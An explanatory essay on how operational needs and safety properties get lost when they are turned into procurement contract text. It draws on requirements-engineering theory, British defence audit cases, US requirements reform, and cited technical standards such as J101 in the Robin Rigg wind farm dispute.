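# Writing functional and safety requirements into procurement contracts when the needed properties are hard to state

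## What is a contract specification, and why are some properties hard to state in one?

A contract specification is the technical text in a purchase contract that binds the supplier. It sets out what the product must do, how well it must do it, and which published standards apply. Buyers of aircraft, trains and hospital software usually write the specification before the product exists, sometimes years before, and a product can meet it and still be useless. The eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters delivered to the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence in December 2001 met their specification. But the ministry still could not use them on operations when the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) came out more than two years later, mainly because it lacked evidence that the flight software met British defence standards. The contract had never required the analysis that would have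 provided this evidence.

### From need to test

An airport might want driverless baggage tugs, the small tractors that pull suitcases between terminal and aircraft. They are already on sale. Changi Airport in Singapore has two in live use between baggage halls, and six more are due on another route later in 2026, according to Airport Industry-News' *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors for airside automation*.

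The airport starts from an operational need, which describes what its people must be able to achieve in their work without referring to any product. Here, the bags must reach the aircraft before the hold closes. The airport then derives user requirements from this need, which are the results users want from the system. For example, a dispatcher wants to send four containers to a given aircraft and know when they will arrive. A system requirement states what the tug must do to produce that result, such as pull a certain load up a certain slope or report its position every few seconds. The contract specification gathers the requirements the supplier must meet, along with the standards it cites. An acceptance criterion is the test and threshold the airport uses to decide whether the tug has met a requirement, such as ten climbs of the steepest ramp with a full load and no stalls. The supplier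 is obliged to deliver only what the specification states, even if that does not meet the operational need.

A functional requirement specifies an action or service the system must perform, such as carrying bags or reporting its position. A safety requirement specifies a harm the system must prevent, or limits how likely or severe that harm may be. Like other requirements, a safety requirement can be written as a performance requirement, which specifies the result and leaves the design to the supplier, or as a design requirement, which specifies how to build the system.

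Both forms appear in Heathrow Airport's *Vehicles and Equipment Airside* (2025), the rules for vehicles on the aircraft side of the airport's security line. These are operating rules, but anyone buying a vehicle for Heathrow has to write them into the contract. A vehicle's turning radius must be no more than 10.15 metres, which is a performance requirement because the maker can choose any steering that achieves it. Every new electric baggage tug ordered after 1 September 2025 must have a three-point seat belt, which is a design requirement. The rule for loaders and catering trucks combines the two by requiring guardrails that are yellow and capable of preventing any person from falling.

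An inspector can check for yellow paint or a seat belt in a minute. Judging whether a rail would stop any fall takes more work, but that requirement leaves the maker free to find a better rail. Design requirements can also remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Heathrow's seat-belt rule, taken literally, covers a driverless tug with no seat. Design requirements are still sometimes right. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a customer who has good reason to insist on Java because they will maintain the software after delivery and have only Java programmers to do it.

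Heathrow also requires that equipment be "safe, fit for its intended purpose". No inspector can settle that one with a tape measure.

### How a product meets its specification and fails its buyer

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gives the clearest account of this kind of failure. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing and recording what a software system is for. In Zave's summary, the paper's lesson is that requirements concern only the environment, because the customer wants something in the world to change and the machine is a means to that.

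They separate three sorts of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page condenses for its students. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge, K, is what holds in the world anyway, machine or no machine. A specification, S, describes the behaviour wanted from the machine in terms of events in which both the machine and the world take part, such as button presses, sensor readings and motor commands. The engineer's job is done when

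K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R without any other fact about the world. (Other texts write D or E for K.) S is narrower than a contract specification, which may also cover paint colours and seat belts. It is the part a supplier can build to without knowing anything about the buyer's world, which makes it both convenient and dangerous.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The passenger's requirement (R) is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. The controller cannot observe the car directly, but it can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Facts about the equipment (K) connect these actions and readings to the car's movement: the car rises when the motor runs upwards, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the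 car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification (S) can therefore simply require the controller to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then switch it off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

Now suppose the equipment wears and the car coasts 12 inches. The car stops nearly four inches too high and somebody trips, even though the controller still does exactly what S prescribes and would pass every test of S.

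In that case K was true at first and later became false, but K can also be false from the start. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a classroom version of an accident in which an aircraft overshot a wet runway. The requirement was that the pilot could engage reverse thrust if, and only if, the aircraft was moving on the runway. The developers assumed that an aircraft moving on a runway has turning wheels, so they made the software allow reverse thrust only when the wheel sensors sent pulses. On the wet runway the wheels slid without turning, so the sensors sent no pulses and the software blocked the pilot's command, as specified.

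Perhaps more often, K is not written down at all. Godfrey and his co-teachers give the example of a level crossing whose gate starts to close when a train is 200 metres away. The gate takes 10 seconds to close, so the crossing is safe only if trains run slower than 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Suppose nobody writes this limit down because every train on the line is slow, and some years later the railway brings in trains that run at 100 km/h. They would cover the 200 metres in about seven seconds and arrive while the gate was still closing, even though the gate's supplier had met S throughout.

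Acceptance tests catch only part of this. Easterbrook divides quality into four questions: whether the program satisfies the specification, whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements given the stated domain knowledge, whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant domain knowledge. The first can be checked entirely objectively, perhaps even by a computer, and is the natural one to write into a contract. The Chinook case concerns the other three. A trial at the buyer's own site can catch more because it tests the program under real conditions, but it covers only the conditions that occur during the trial.

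Godfrey and colleagues treat the formula as a guideline rather than a proof, because K and R describe physical reality and any such description is approximate. An accurate K for a road junction would contain something like "99.99% of drivers stop at a red light", and then R follows only with some probability. For ordinary software, S is the one part of the formula a buyer can hope to state exactly, but they add that S also becomes informal for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data.

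### Five kinds of property that resist wording

Weight, top speed and delivery date are fairly easy to state in a contract. Other properties are hard to state for different reasons, and a remedy for one difficulty may do nothing for another. At least five kinds of difficulty are worth distinguishing, though a single phrase can involve several.

Some properties rest on tacit knowledge, which people use well but cannot put into words. A baker knows by touch when dough is ready. If she orders a kneading machine, she can reject a bad batch in a second, but she has no number to give the manufacturer. The requirement R itself is then missing from the contract, although the buyer would recognise it at once.

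One difficulty with K is that it depends on context. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a password. In an office, it keeps strangers out because staff remember their passwords and don't share them. In a care home, residents forget their passwords and share them, so the same lock doesn't keep strangers out, even though it works just as well. A buyer who writes "secure" has a particular building in mind, but a reader can't tell which one from the word alone.

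A third kind of property is a result that many parts produce together. Whether cars collide at a junction depends on the lights, the drivers, the brakes and the power supply. The supplier of the traffic lights can promise that they will never show green in both directions at once, but it can't promise that there will be no collisions, because other people control most of these factors.

The absence of harm is also hard to specify. Pressing a button is enough to check that a toy plays a tune, but checking that it will never hurt a child would mean trying everything children do with toys. Jackson points out that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He also gives the form a prohibition must take before anyone can build to it: "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where the machine can work out the condition c from what it has sensed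 and done, and controls the event e itself. A toy controls its motor and speaker, but it doesn't control choking, so "must not choke a child" has to stay an R, and someone must find an S and a K that together entail it.

Finally, some needs arise only after the contract is signed. Easterbrook observes that few people knew they wanted a camera in their phone until they saw one, and a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she would like it to do. He adds that delivering a system changes the problem it was meant to solve, so a buyer who freezes the requirements early risks getting a product that is useless on arrival. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what happens in every situation, and needs of this sort guarantee that a long contract will be incomplete.

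### "Work safely around ground staff"

Suppose the airport's safety manager adds a line to the draft specification saying that the tug must work safely around ground staff. Everyone in the room knows what she means, but the line contains all five kinds.

British airports have never had to define safe driving in detail for human drivers, because they can examine the driver instead. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Requirement for an Airside Driving Permit (ADP) Scheme* (2026) requires a road licence, medical fitness, theoretical and practical training, and an assessment of competence. The authority defines competence as enough knowledge, skill and ability "to perform safely in an appropriate work setting". This works because an examiner can recognise safe driving, and the candidate has a lifetime's practice at guessing what other people are about to do. Nobody has written down how a good driver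 can tell that a loader walking backwards has not noticed the tug. This knowledge is tacit, and the supplier of a driverless tug needs some substitute for it.

The meaning of "around" depends on context. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a driverless tug on trial at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport can "brake in time and maintain sufficient distance". The distance needed depends on speed, load, surface and light. The tractors that the ground handler dnata runs in Dubai pull up to four baggage containers at up to 15 km/h, according to the Dubai Media Office's *dnata rolls out autonomous vehicles in airport operations*. A gap that is long enough for one of these tractors when it is unloaded on dry concrete may be too short when it is fully loaded in rain.

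An injury-free shift also depends on several parties. A guide from the American National Academies divides an airport's risk assessment for such vehicles into five parts: the mission, people, machine, management procedures and surrounding environment. The tug's supplier provides the machine, while the airport and its contractors control most of the rest, including where staff may walk.

"Safely" means without causing harm, and the list of cases this covers is open-ended. It includes the mechanic lying under a cart, the dropped glove, and the passenger's child who has wandered through the wrong door. In Jackson's terms, a supplier can build to "do not drive forward while the front scanner reports an object within three metres", but not to "do not injure anyone". Inferring the second from the first depends on claims about scanners, brakes and people, any of which may be false. The airport can't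 solve this by demanding safety alone, because a tug that never left its parking bay would injure no one but would not do the work that the line also requires.

Some needs will arise later because the ground staff will change their habits. Jackson insists that K must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and he includes human habits among things notoriously hard to predict. Loaders who learn that the tug always stops may begin to step in front of it to save a few seconds. The airport will then want something from the tug that nobody thought of when the contract was signed.

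For a long time, a person on board handled whatever the specification left out, at no extra charge and without anyone recording it as a requirement. When the National Academies surveyed the field in 2020, every automated vehicle operating near aircraft had a driver or operator who could respond immediately to something unexpected. The Schiphol trial also keeps an operator in the vehicle, but at Changi the operator has moved to a control centre.

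The airport cannot yet copy finished wording from its regulators either. In Britain, it needs the Civil Aviation Authority's approval before any driverless operation on the aircraft side. In the United States, the aviation regulator is still exploring research "with the intent of developing standards and guidance", according to the FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems on Airports* page. A *State-of-Technology Review* (2026) of these vehicles found that airports can test them successfully, but listed validation among the open challenges.

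## How does an operational need become contract text, and what is lost on the way?

A defence ministry buying a warship radar passes the need from office to office, and each office writes its own document, whereas an airport buying eight baggage tugs can put the dispatcher, the engineer and the lawyer in one room until they agree on the wording. The people in a defence programme also change. Among the 20 British programmes in the National Audit Office's *Improving the performance of major equipment contracts* (2021), the median programme had been running for 77 months, and the median official in charge had been in post for 22 months. The person who finally compares the product with the need is therefore probably working from documents that someone else wrote.

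### The British chain

The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) describes the process the Ministry of Defence then used to turn operational needs into contract text, and the one about to replace it.

In the older version, military planners consulted the ministry's purchasing arm, the users and industry, then wrote a Staff Requirement, which was supposed to state the equipment's operational purpose unambiguously. The ministry derived acceptance criteria from it, added "Agreed Characteristics" that detailed those criteria further, and put both into the contract. The procedure relied on the inference that equipment which complies with the contract will also satisfy the Staff Requirement. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the contract is S and the Staff Requirement is R. The auditors' diagram of the procedure has a box for each of those documents but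 none for the domain knowledge, K, needed to connect them.

The ministry also accepted equipment twice. The purchasing arm first checked that the product complied with the contract (acceptance off-contract), and the armed forces then checked that it met their needs (acceptance into service). The second check might reveal a need the contract had left out, but by then the ministry had usually agreed that the supplier had fulfilled the contract. The two sides could also disagree about what counted as finished. In early 1998, the purchasers of Boxer, a military telecommunications network, argued that it was operational because it was working and 97 per cent complete. The users refused to agree until they had the complete system.

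The newer version, which the ministry called Smart Acceptance, split the Staff Requirement into two documents. A Capability Manager, who speaks for the users, writes a User Requirements Document that states the results they want and how the ministry will verify them. The project team leader then works with the Capability Manager on a System Requirements Document, which pairs each system requirement with an acceptance criterion. The project team leader uses these criteria as the basis for the contract. The ministry has revised its procedures since this plan from 2000, but the order of the steps is sensible for any large buyer.

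Each step can drop something different.

When planners turn a need into a written requirement, they tend to drop the reason for a number. The Staff Requirement for the AS90, a self-propelled gun, called for a barrel that would last 2,500 full-charge firings. The planners had carried the figure over from earlier guns. The contract repeated it accurately, but nobody reading the contract could have known whether it was a real need or a figure kept out of habit. Meanwhile, more energetic propellants that wore barrels out faster had come into use, and in a severe trial the barrel lasted only half as long as required. The users decided that half was acceptable, partly because longer barrels were already on order for most of the fleet.

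When a writer translates the result a user needs into the behaviour of a system, everything else that contributes to that result is left out. According to the National Audit Office's *Defence capabilities* (2020), the ministry now tracks user requirements across eight "defence lines of development", which include equipment, training, personnel, infrastructure and logistics. An equipment contract can fully cover the equipment line and still leave users without the result they asked for. The F-35 fighter, for example, formally entered British service with no training simulators available.

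Turning a need into contract text can also replace a required result with a design. The Staff Requirement for a class of minehunters required the ships to recover a remote-controlled mine-disposal submersible in high seas. The ministry approved the builder's drawings, and the contract obliged the builder to follow them. The first five ships had trouble recovering the submersible in the specified sea states because the ship's own motion churned up the water at the stern. The ministry had to pay for new cranes because the builder had followed the drawings.

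Finally, an acceptance criterion leaves out whatever the test doesn't check. The contract for the Challenger II tank set a reliability requirement and provided for a production test by the manufacturer. The tanks passed that test but then failed the ministry's own reliability trial, with results well below the contracted figure. The ministry concluded that it could not reject them for missing the reliability requirement, because they had passed the test that the contract prescribed. I would not assume that every contract works this way.

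A test can miss a problem that depends on something as small as the position of a seat. Test pilots thoroughly checked the autopilot of the Sea King Mk 3a rescue helicopter and found no problems, but they had mostly flown with the adjustable seat in a middle position. Service pilots pushed it fully forward and up for a better view, which made them more likely to foul the controls and switch the autopilot off by accident. The manufacturer moved the control stick at no extra charge.

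### One need in four lines

The baggage tug shows how ordinary these losses are. The sample text below is invented, with one word going missing at each step.

| Document | Sample text | Word lost from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Operational need | Full containers must reach the aircraft before the hold closes, in wet weather and on a busy apron. | |
| User requirement | A dispatcher can get four full containers to the farthest stand within twelve minutes, wet or dry. | busy |
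| System requirement | The tug shall tow four full containers 2 km in ten minutes. | wet |
| Acceptance criterion | The tug shall complete the 2 km test route in ten minutes with four containers attached, in nine runs out of ten. | full |

A supplier can satisfy the last line with a tug that pulls four empty containers round a dry, deserted circuit. On a rainy Friday evening, the same tug pulls two tonnes of suitcases, brakes earlier on wet concrete, and stops for every loader who crosses the apron (the area where aircraft park). The trip takes eighteen minutes, so the bags miss the flight even though the supplier passed the test.

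Nobody in this example is careless. The dispatcher leaves out "busy" because human drivers have always found a way through the traffic, so she has never thought of it as a requirement. The engineer leaves out "wet" because she assumes that a vehicle sold to airports works in the rain. The test planner leaves out "full" because loading the containers for every run would take all week. Each of them could justify their line by pointing to the one directly above it, so the loss is obvious only to someone who compares the last line with the first.

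A subtler loss occurs in the second line, where "before the hold closes" becomes "within twelve minutes". The number is easier to test, and it is right as long as the airline keeps its present timetable. But if the airline later shortens the time its aircraft spend on the ground, the gun barrel's problem recurs, because the contract will still allow the tug ten minutes for its run, a figure the engineer worked out from the old twelve.

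The airport would do better to fill the containers for the test than to rely on more contract text. It could print the third line in the contract alongside the fourth and feel safer, since the third line keeps the word "full". If it does, then after Challenger II it should at least add a clause stating that passing the test does not release the supplier from the requirement.

### How often the contract misses the requirement

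In its 2000 report, the National Audit Office tried to count such cases. It identified 78 pieces of equipment, each worth £10 million or more, that the ministry had accepted between 1993 and 1998. From these it drew a stratified random sample of 43, aiming for equal representation of land, sea and air, and posted a questionnaire to each project's manager. It got 40 usable replies and followed up five of them with visits.

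When the ministry accepted the equipment off-contract, 40 per cent of it fully met the operational requirement. In one third of cases, the acceptance criteria in the contract did not fully reflect the Staff Requirement.

The one-third figure is the better measure of what is lost when a need becomes contract text. The survey doesn't support blaming bad drafting for the whole 60 per cent. Where equipment fell short, the ministry held the contractor liable for putting it right in about half the cases and granted a concession releasing the contractor from doing so in the other half. Both responses imply that the contractor had an obligation, so in many of these projects the requirement had probably reached the contract and the product failed to meet it. The report doesn't show how far the two groups of projects overlap.

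Not all the shortfalls were serious. Two minehunters had to run about one knot below the required speed for a while because of worries about their gearing. A short-range air-defence missile achieved 79.5 per cent reliability against a required 90, but it was more lethal than required at long range. In most cases where the ministry granted concessions, it had decided that the shortfall did not affect military capability, given how circumstances had changed since the planners wrote the requirement.

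The survey's questionnaires were filled in by the people running the projects, and some questions called for judgement as well as facts. Respondents may have been kind to their own contracts, in which case one third is too low. The sample is also small. If the forty replies are treated as a simple random sample from the 78, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, and the auditors did not try to extrapolate. The survey covers a single ministry and is more than a quarter of a century old. One third is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often contracts in general miss the buyer's requirement, but it is decent evidence that the contracts of a large, experienced buyer with written procedures often did.

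The same survey also found that most projects (85 per cent in one passage of the report, 90 in another) needed further trials between acceptance off-contract and acceptance into service. Forty per cent of those trials revealed problems in meeting the Staff Requirement.

### A radar and a range computer

The most expensive example in the report, the Type 996 radar, was not part of the survey sample. It entered service with the Royal Navy in 1991 as the main sensor for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. It finds targets for the Seawolf and Sea Dart missile systems, and the navy fitted it to aircraft carriers, destroyers and frigates.

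The ministry bought the radar off the shelf in 1983 against a Cardinal Points Specification, a short document that sets out the main points of performance. The supplier, Siemens Plessey Systems, met this specification, but the radar did not fully meet the Staff Requirement because it had shortcomings in tracking objects and was too often unavailable.

From 1992 the ministry paid for a series of modifications, which helped somewhat. In April 1999 it concluded that only a new track extractor, the part that turns radar echoes into tracks of moving objects, would meet the requirement in full. It ordered one and placed a separate contract to improve availability. The National Audit Office put the expected cost of the whole remedy at £45.1 million. Both contracts went to British Aerospace, whose defence systems company was the original supplier under a new name. The ministry paid for the work because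 it had no claim against the firm for the missing performance.

Across the whole study, the auditors identified £60 million of costs from accepted equipment that did not fully meet requirements. If that total includes the radar, as seems likely, the radar's specification alone accounts for three quarters of it. Such losses may well be very uneven, with trivial omissions in many contracts and very costly ones in a few. The average loss would then be a poor guide for a buyer deciding how much checking to pay for.

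The report doesn't reproduce the wording of the Cardinal Points Specification, so it is hard to tell whether the drafters omitted tracking and availability or set the figures too low. Buying off the shelf may have contributed, because a buyer looking at a finished product can easily write down what it does and mistake that for what the ship needs. That is a guess about this case, but the airport could make the same mistake with tugs that are already on sale.

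The loss came earlier in the chain for the computer at the army's missile range in the Hebrides, a £16 million system that range staff use to monitor and control live firings. The Staff Requirement gave no guidelines for acceptance, so whoever wrote the contract had none to copy, and the contract allowed the supplier, GEC Marconi, to do only minimal testing. The supplier owned the system until the ministry initially accepted it, so the users could not run their own tests before then. When they did, the system failed.

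GEC Marconi carried out extensive rework at no charge, so the ministry did much better financially than it had with the radar. But the ministry also deleted parts of the requirement, including the ability to track Skyflash, an air-to-air missile, and cost totals don't include the loss of those capabilities.

For some purchases, the buyer never set acceptance criteria. The ministry bought the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile through a government-to-government sale, the only kind the United States would allow, so it had no contract with the manufacturer. It relied on the criteria that the United States used for its own missiles. British aircraft might expose the missile to different conditions, so passing the American tests did not show that it met the British requirement.

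### What later audits add

The two later British audits suggest that the problem persisted after Smart Acceptance, though neither repeats the count of acceptance criteria that missed the requirement.

For its 2020 report, the National Audit Office examined eight programmes as they passed major milestones. The ministry lets the responsible official declare a milestone with "exceptions", meaning that the equipment has missed some of the criteria or has not been fully tested against them. Five of the programmes had 102 exceptions in total, 67 of them on the F-35. The most common reason was that current performance was "good enough", which the ministry's guidance does not define. Several programmes needed more development work because the original specification did not meet users' needs.

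These numbers don't update the one-third figure, because the auditors did not choose the eight programmes to be representative and did not study how the ministry arrived at its requirements. An exception also shows that someone compared the product with a criterion and recorded the difference, which is better than not noticing it. I worry more about the limits that were not recorded than about the 67 exceptions that were. Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone, reached its final milestone in 2018 although the army could not deploy it in certain weather. That limit, which corresponds to the word "wet" in the tug's table, was not among the exceptions the ministry recorded.

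More paperwork does not obviously solve the problem. The ministry declared its six Type 45 destroyers in service between 2010 and 2013, while their engines were giving trouble. The ships it sent to the Gulf in 2012 and 2013 had a propulsion incident about every two days at sea. In 2014 the official responsible reported that the users did not clearly understand what the ships could do, and blamed "multiple layers of acceptance criteria". There was no single statement of what the ships should be able to do at each stage. Each layer may have been reasonable when someone added it, but anyone checking whether the ship met the need had to assemble the answer from all of them.

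The need can also change after the contract is signed. The 2021 audit found that the ministry had changed its requirements for the Ajax armoured vehicle after signing, which made the supplier's cost and schedule targets harder to meet and led both sides to renegotiate parts of the contract. A buyer who discovers late that the contract omits a requirement can often add it, but a supplier without competitors has little reason to keep the price low.

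### The American chain since 2025

Until 2025 the United States had a comparable chain, with a heavier approval stage at the top. Under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, a military service began with an Initial Capabilities Document, which described a gap in what the forces could do. A later capability document set key performance parameters, the few figures a system had to reach to be worth buying. The programme office then translated these into a system specification for the contract. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs, was at the top of the chain and validated the capability documents before a programme could move on.

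The key performance parameters gave some protection against lost words, because senior officers knew and watched them. A need that did not become one of them was easier to give up to save money or time. But approvals were slow. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) claims that JCIDS once took 800 days to approve a single requirement document. The piece is plainly hostile to JCIDS, so 800 days is unlikely to be typical, but a need can change even during a wait half that long.

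On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo*, 2025). The decision returned requirements to the individual services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

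Under the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the memo dated 7 November, the council stops validating the services' documents as far as the law allows and instead ranks "Key Operational Problems" once a year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board picks problems from the top of that list and recommends money for solutions from a reserve that starts with the 2027 budget. Between the council and the board, a Mission Engineering and Integration Activity explains the problems to industry and runs experiments to find out what might work. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported on 30 January that the Pentagon had formally put a detailed replacement framework in place.

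The experiments are the most interesting change for translating needs into contracts. If engineers try a prototype against the operational problem before anyone fixes the specification, they may discover that "busy" matters in time to include it. The services must also review their own procedures, partly to give purchasing staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or cost. Staff who understand the need could use that freedom to drop a figure that nobody requires, like the AS90's barrel life. But with fewer people checking, those who have only the specification to go on could also drop a word that mattered.

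It is too early to know which will happen more often, and the first audit is mixed. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, attributes billions of dollars of disappointing purchases partly to old policies that made it hard to incorporate users' feedback. New weapons took 12 years on average to reach the forces. The services' reform plans provide for more input from the people affected, but GAO found that the plans did not fully adopt other practices of leading companies, such as developing a product in repeated rounds. It also found that the services hesitated to give the managers of their weapons portfolios full power to make trade-offs.

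In The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, a former head of the US Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which supplied troops in Afghanistan at short notice, complains that requirements "still originate in headquarters" rather than with the soldiers who see the problem first-hand. His example is defence against small drones, where a new variant appears every week and a software update that defeats a jammer takes hours. He wants companies to send engineers to operational units before they propose anything, and to build products they can change within weeks.

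## What do cited technical standards add to a contract, and what do they hide?

The airport wrote all the sample lines for the baggage tug itself. In most real contracts, much of the technical text comes from cited standards, which are published documents on how to build or test a kind of product. A clause stating that the brakes shall comply with a named standard makes that standard part of the contract, as if its full text were written there.

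Citing technical standards helps both the buyer and the supplier. In *Guide Specifications and Reference Specification System*, Mathey and Clifton (1989) studied the model texts from which the US Navy wrote its building contracts. They point out that without citations, a specification for concrete would have to describe every test of the material, the equipment for each test and how to calibrate it. Suppliers have usually worked to the same standards before, and laboratories already own the equipment. But the buyer also agrees to a great deal of text that perhaps nobody in her office has read.

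### What becomes binding

Standards mix requirements with advice, usually using "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. In its model texts, the Navy told contractors to read every "should" in certain standards as "shall". One such sentence in a contract can turn a long list of recommendations into obligations, including some that their writers never meant to apply everywhere.

A buyer can tailor a standard by citing only the parts that the product needs, or by changing a figure that doesn't suit it. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for Defense Specifications* (1995) recommends this. It also recommends keeping a permanent record of the reason for each requirement, including the source of any number. With such a record, readers of the AS90 contract could have found out where the figure of 2,500 firings came from.

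The same document suggests asking what each requirement will make the contractor do. Some citations fail this test. The Navy's text on concrete cited an American Concrete Institute standard to cover the mechanical connectors that join reinforcing bars. Mathey and Clifton found that the standard contained no requirements for connectors, only a remark that builders may use them "subject to acceptance". Anyone who read only the contract would have assumed that the standard covered them.

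Standards bodies also revise their documents, so the contract has to establish which edition applies. In 1995, American defence solicitations normally named an index listing the applicable editions, so that all bidders priced the same set. But drafters don't always keep up with revisions. Outdated editions were the most common problem Mathey and Clifton found. Litton/PRC's *Performance Requirements Study* (1999) reviewed 25 American defence solicitations. One, for reliability testing, cited a cancelled military standard. Another, for digital telephone lines, cited both the 1983 and 1990 editions of the same AT&T document.

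If a contract cites a dated edition of a standard, it keeps any mistake in that edition, but if it cites the standard without a date, the supplier's obligations can change after the supplier has agreed a price if the standard is revised.

### Documents that cite documents

If a contract cites 20 documents, each of those cites 10, and each of those cites 10 more, the total is 20 + 200 + 2,000 = 2,220 documents, provided none repeats. Twenty is a plausible starting figure. One solicitation in the Litton/PRC review, for a large deployable aircraft hangar, cited more than 20 documents, including fire tests for fabrics and a markup language for electronic documents.

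The 20 documents that the contract itself cites are the first tier, the documents they cite are the second tier, and so on. Mathey and Clifton found 31 first-tier documents in the Navy's text for minor concrete work. They traced the citations from just one of these and counted 18 documents in the second tier, 127 in the third and 670 in the fourth. These counts include repeats, but with 30 first-tier documents still to trace, Mathey and Clifton thought the total could run into the thousands.

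Most of the cited material is less alarming than its volume suggests. In one study of three texts, over 80 per cent of the documents in the second to fourth tiers of citations concerned testing. A standard for concrete might cite a strength test, which in turn cites a standard for the testing machine, and a builder can reasonably leave the machine to the laboratory. But a requirement for the product itself may appear among the calibration procedures, where few people will look for it.

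Mathey and Clifton recommended that contractors be responsible only for the first tier of cited documents. Five years later, the Department of Defense adopted a similar rule in Defense Secretary William Perry's memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (1994). During production, the contractor must follow the documents cited directly in the product specification. Documents in lower tiers are for guidance only, unless the contract itself cites them.

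The rule gives a supplier a list short enough to read and price. But it also lets a requirement stop being binding without anyone deciding to drop it, so the 1995 guidance warns drafters to write any critical lower-tier requirement into the specification itself.

Suppose the airport's specification cites a standard for towing vehicles, and that standard leaves the brake test to a second document, which prescribes a wet surface. Under the American rule, the wet test is only guidance. The airport's engineer, who once read the second document, believes that the contract covers rain, but the supplier's lawyer knows that it doesn't. The airport could fix this by adding one line that gives a stopping distance on wet concrete, but only if somebody notices that the line is missing.

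To notice gaps, someone on the buyer's side has to read down through the tiers of cited documents, which the rule spares the supplier from doing. The rule is probably still worthwhile, because the buyer does this reading once, whereas every bidder would otherwise have to do it separately. But a buyer who adopts the rule and skips the reading gets a shorter contract with unknown gaps. The rule comes from American defence purchasing. In other contracts, how far down the obligations reach depends on the wording of the contract and of each cited document.

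### Two tanks on one bridge

Cited documents can also contradict the contract. The contract for "Bridging for the 90s", a British military bridging system, cited several other documents, including standard specifications for military bridges. The National Audit Office found that the acceptance criteria contained several contradictions, which emerged during development and left the contractor free to choose which requirement to meet.

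In one contradiction, the requirement was for a 32-metre bridge that one main battle tank at a time could cross, but the contract also cited the *Trilateral Design and Test Code for Military Bridging*, under which tanks had to be able to cross at a spacing of 30.5 metres. At that spacing, a second tank could in theory drive onto the bridge before the first had left it. A designer who read only the requirement would plan for the weight of one tank, although the code made it necessary to consider two.

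The ministry relaxed the spacing rule because it made no material difference to performance. If the spacing is the gap between the tanks, this is probably because both are on the bridge only when they are within 1.5 metres of opposite ends, where their weight bends it very little. If the code had called for a spacing of 15 metres, the same kind of contradiction could have led to a much stronger bridge or a dangerous one.

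Many contracts include an order of precedence, a clause that ranks the documents in case they conflict. The Department of Defense ranks the text of its 1995 standard above the documents it cites, with laws and regulations above both. A similar clause for the bridge would have put the one-tank requirement above the code, whether or not the closer spacing mattered to the army, because the clause settles conflicts by rank, regardless of which document is right. For safety requirements, a better default may be to apply the stricter one, though even this needs care, because a tug that brakes harder is safer for the loader in front of it but may be worse for the containers behind.

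### A standard with a mistake in it

The wind farm at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland, had a harder problem because the standard itself was wrong. In December 2006 the energy company E.ON hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design, make and install the foundations for 60 turbines, according to Gowling WLG's *Breach of contract despite absence of negligence*. E.ON's Technical Requirements called for the design to follow J101, an independent certification agency's international standard for offshore wind turbine structures.

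*MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, describes an error in the standard J101. One of the standard's formulae for calculating aspects of the foundations used a fixed value for a quantity, δ. That value was wrong by a factor of about ten, so anyone who used the formula would substantially overestimate the strength of the foundations. The error was found only later, in a review. Højgaard finished the installation in February 2009, and the grouted connections began to fail soon afterwards. The two companies agreed to carry out the repairs first and let the courts decide who should pay the €26.25 million cost.

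In Zave and Jackson's terms, J101 supplied part of K, the statements about the world that connect a design to a result. Højgaard's design relied on K, which was false.

HSF Kramer's *Contractors liability for design interpreting potentially conflicting standards* (2017) sets out the wording of several obligations in the contract that were relevant to the dispute.

| Provision | What Højgaard had to do | Did it? |
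|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.1(iv) | Follow recognised international standards and good industry practice, including reasonable skill and care | Yes |
| Paragraph 3.2.2.2(i) | Prepare the detailed design in accordance with J101 | Yes |
| Paragraph 3.2.2.2(ii) | Produce a design that would "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement" | No |
| Clause 8.1(x) | Make the works fit for purpose, as determined by the specification | No |

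Paragraph 3.1 described the requirements as minimum ones and made Højgaard responsible for identifying any areas that needed a more rigorous design.

The three courts that heard the case disagreed. The High Court held Højgaard liable because it had promised a 20-year life as well as compliance with J101, and one promise did not cancel the other. The Court of Appeal found the 20-year promise inconsistent with the rest of the contract and applied the order of precedence, which ranked the general conditions above the Technical Requirements. It considered a sentence in a technical schedule "too slender a thread" to support a warranty of that size. Hill Dickinson's *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON* reports that the same court complained of documents "of multiple authorship, which contain much loose wording".

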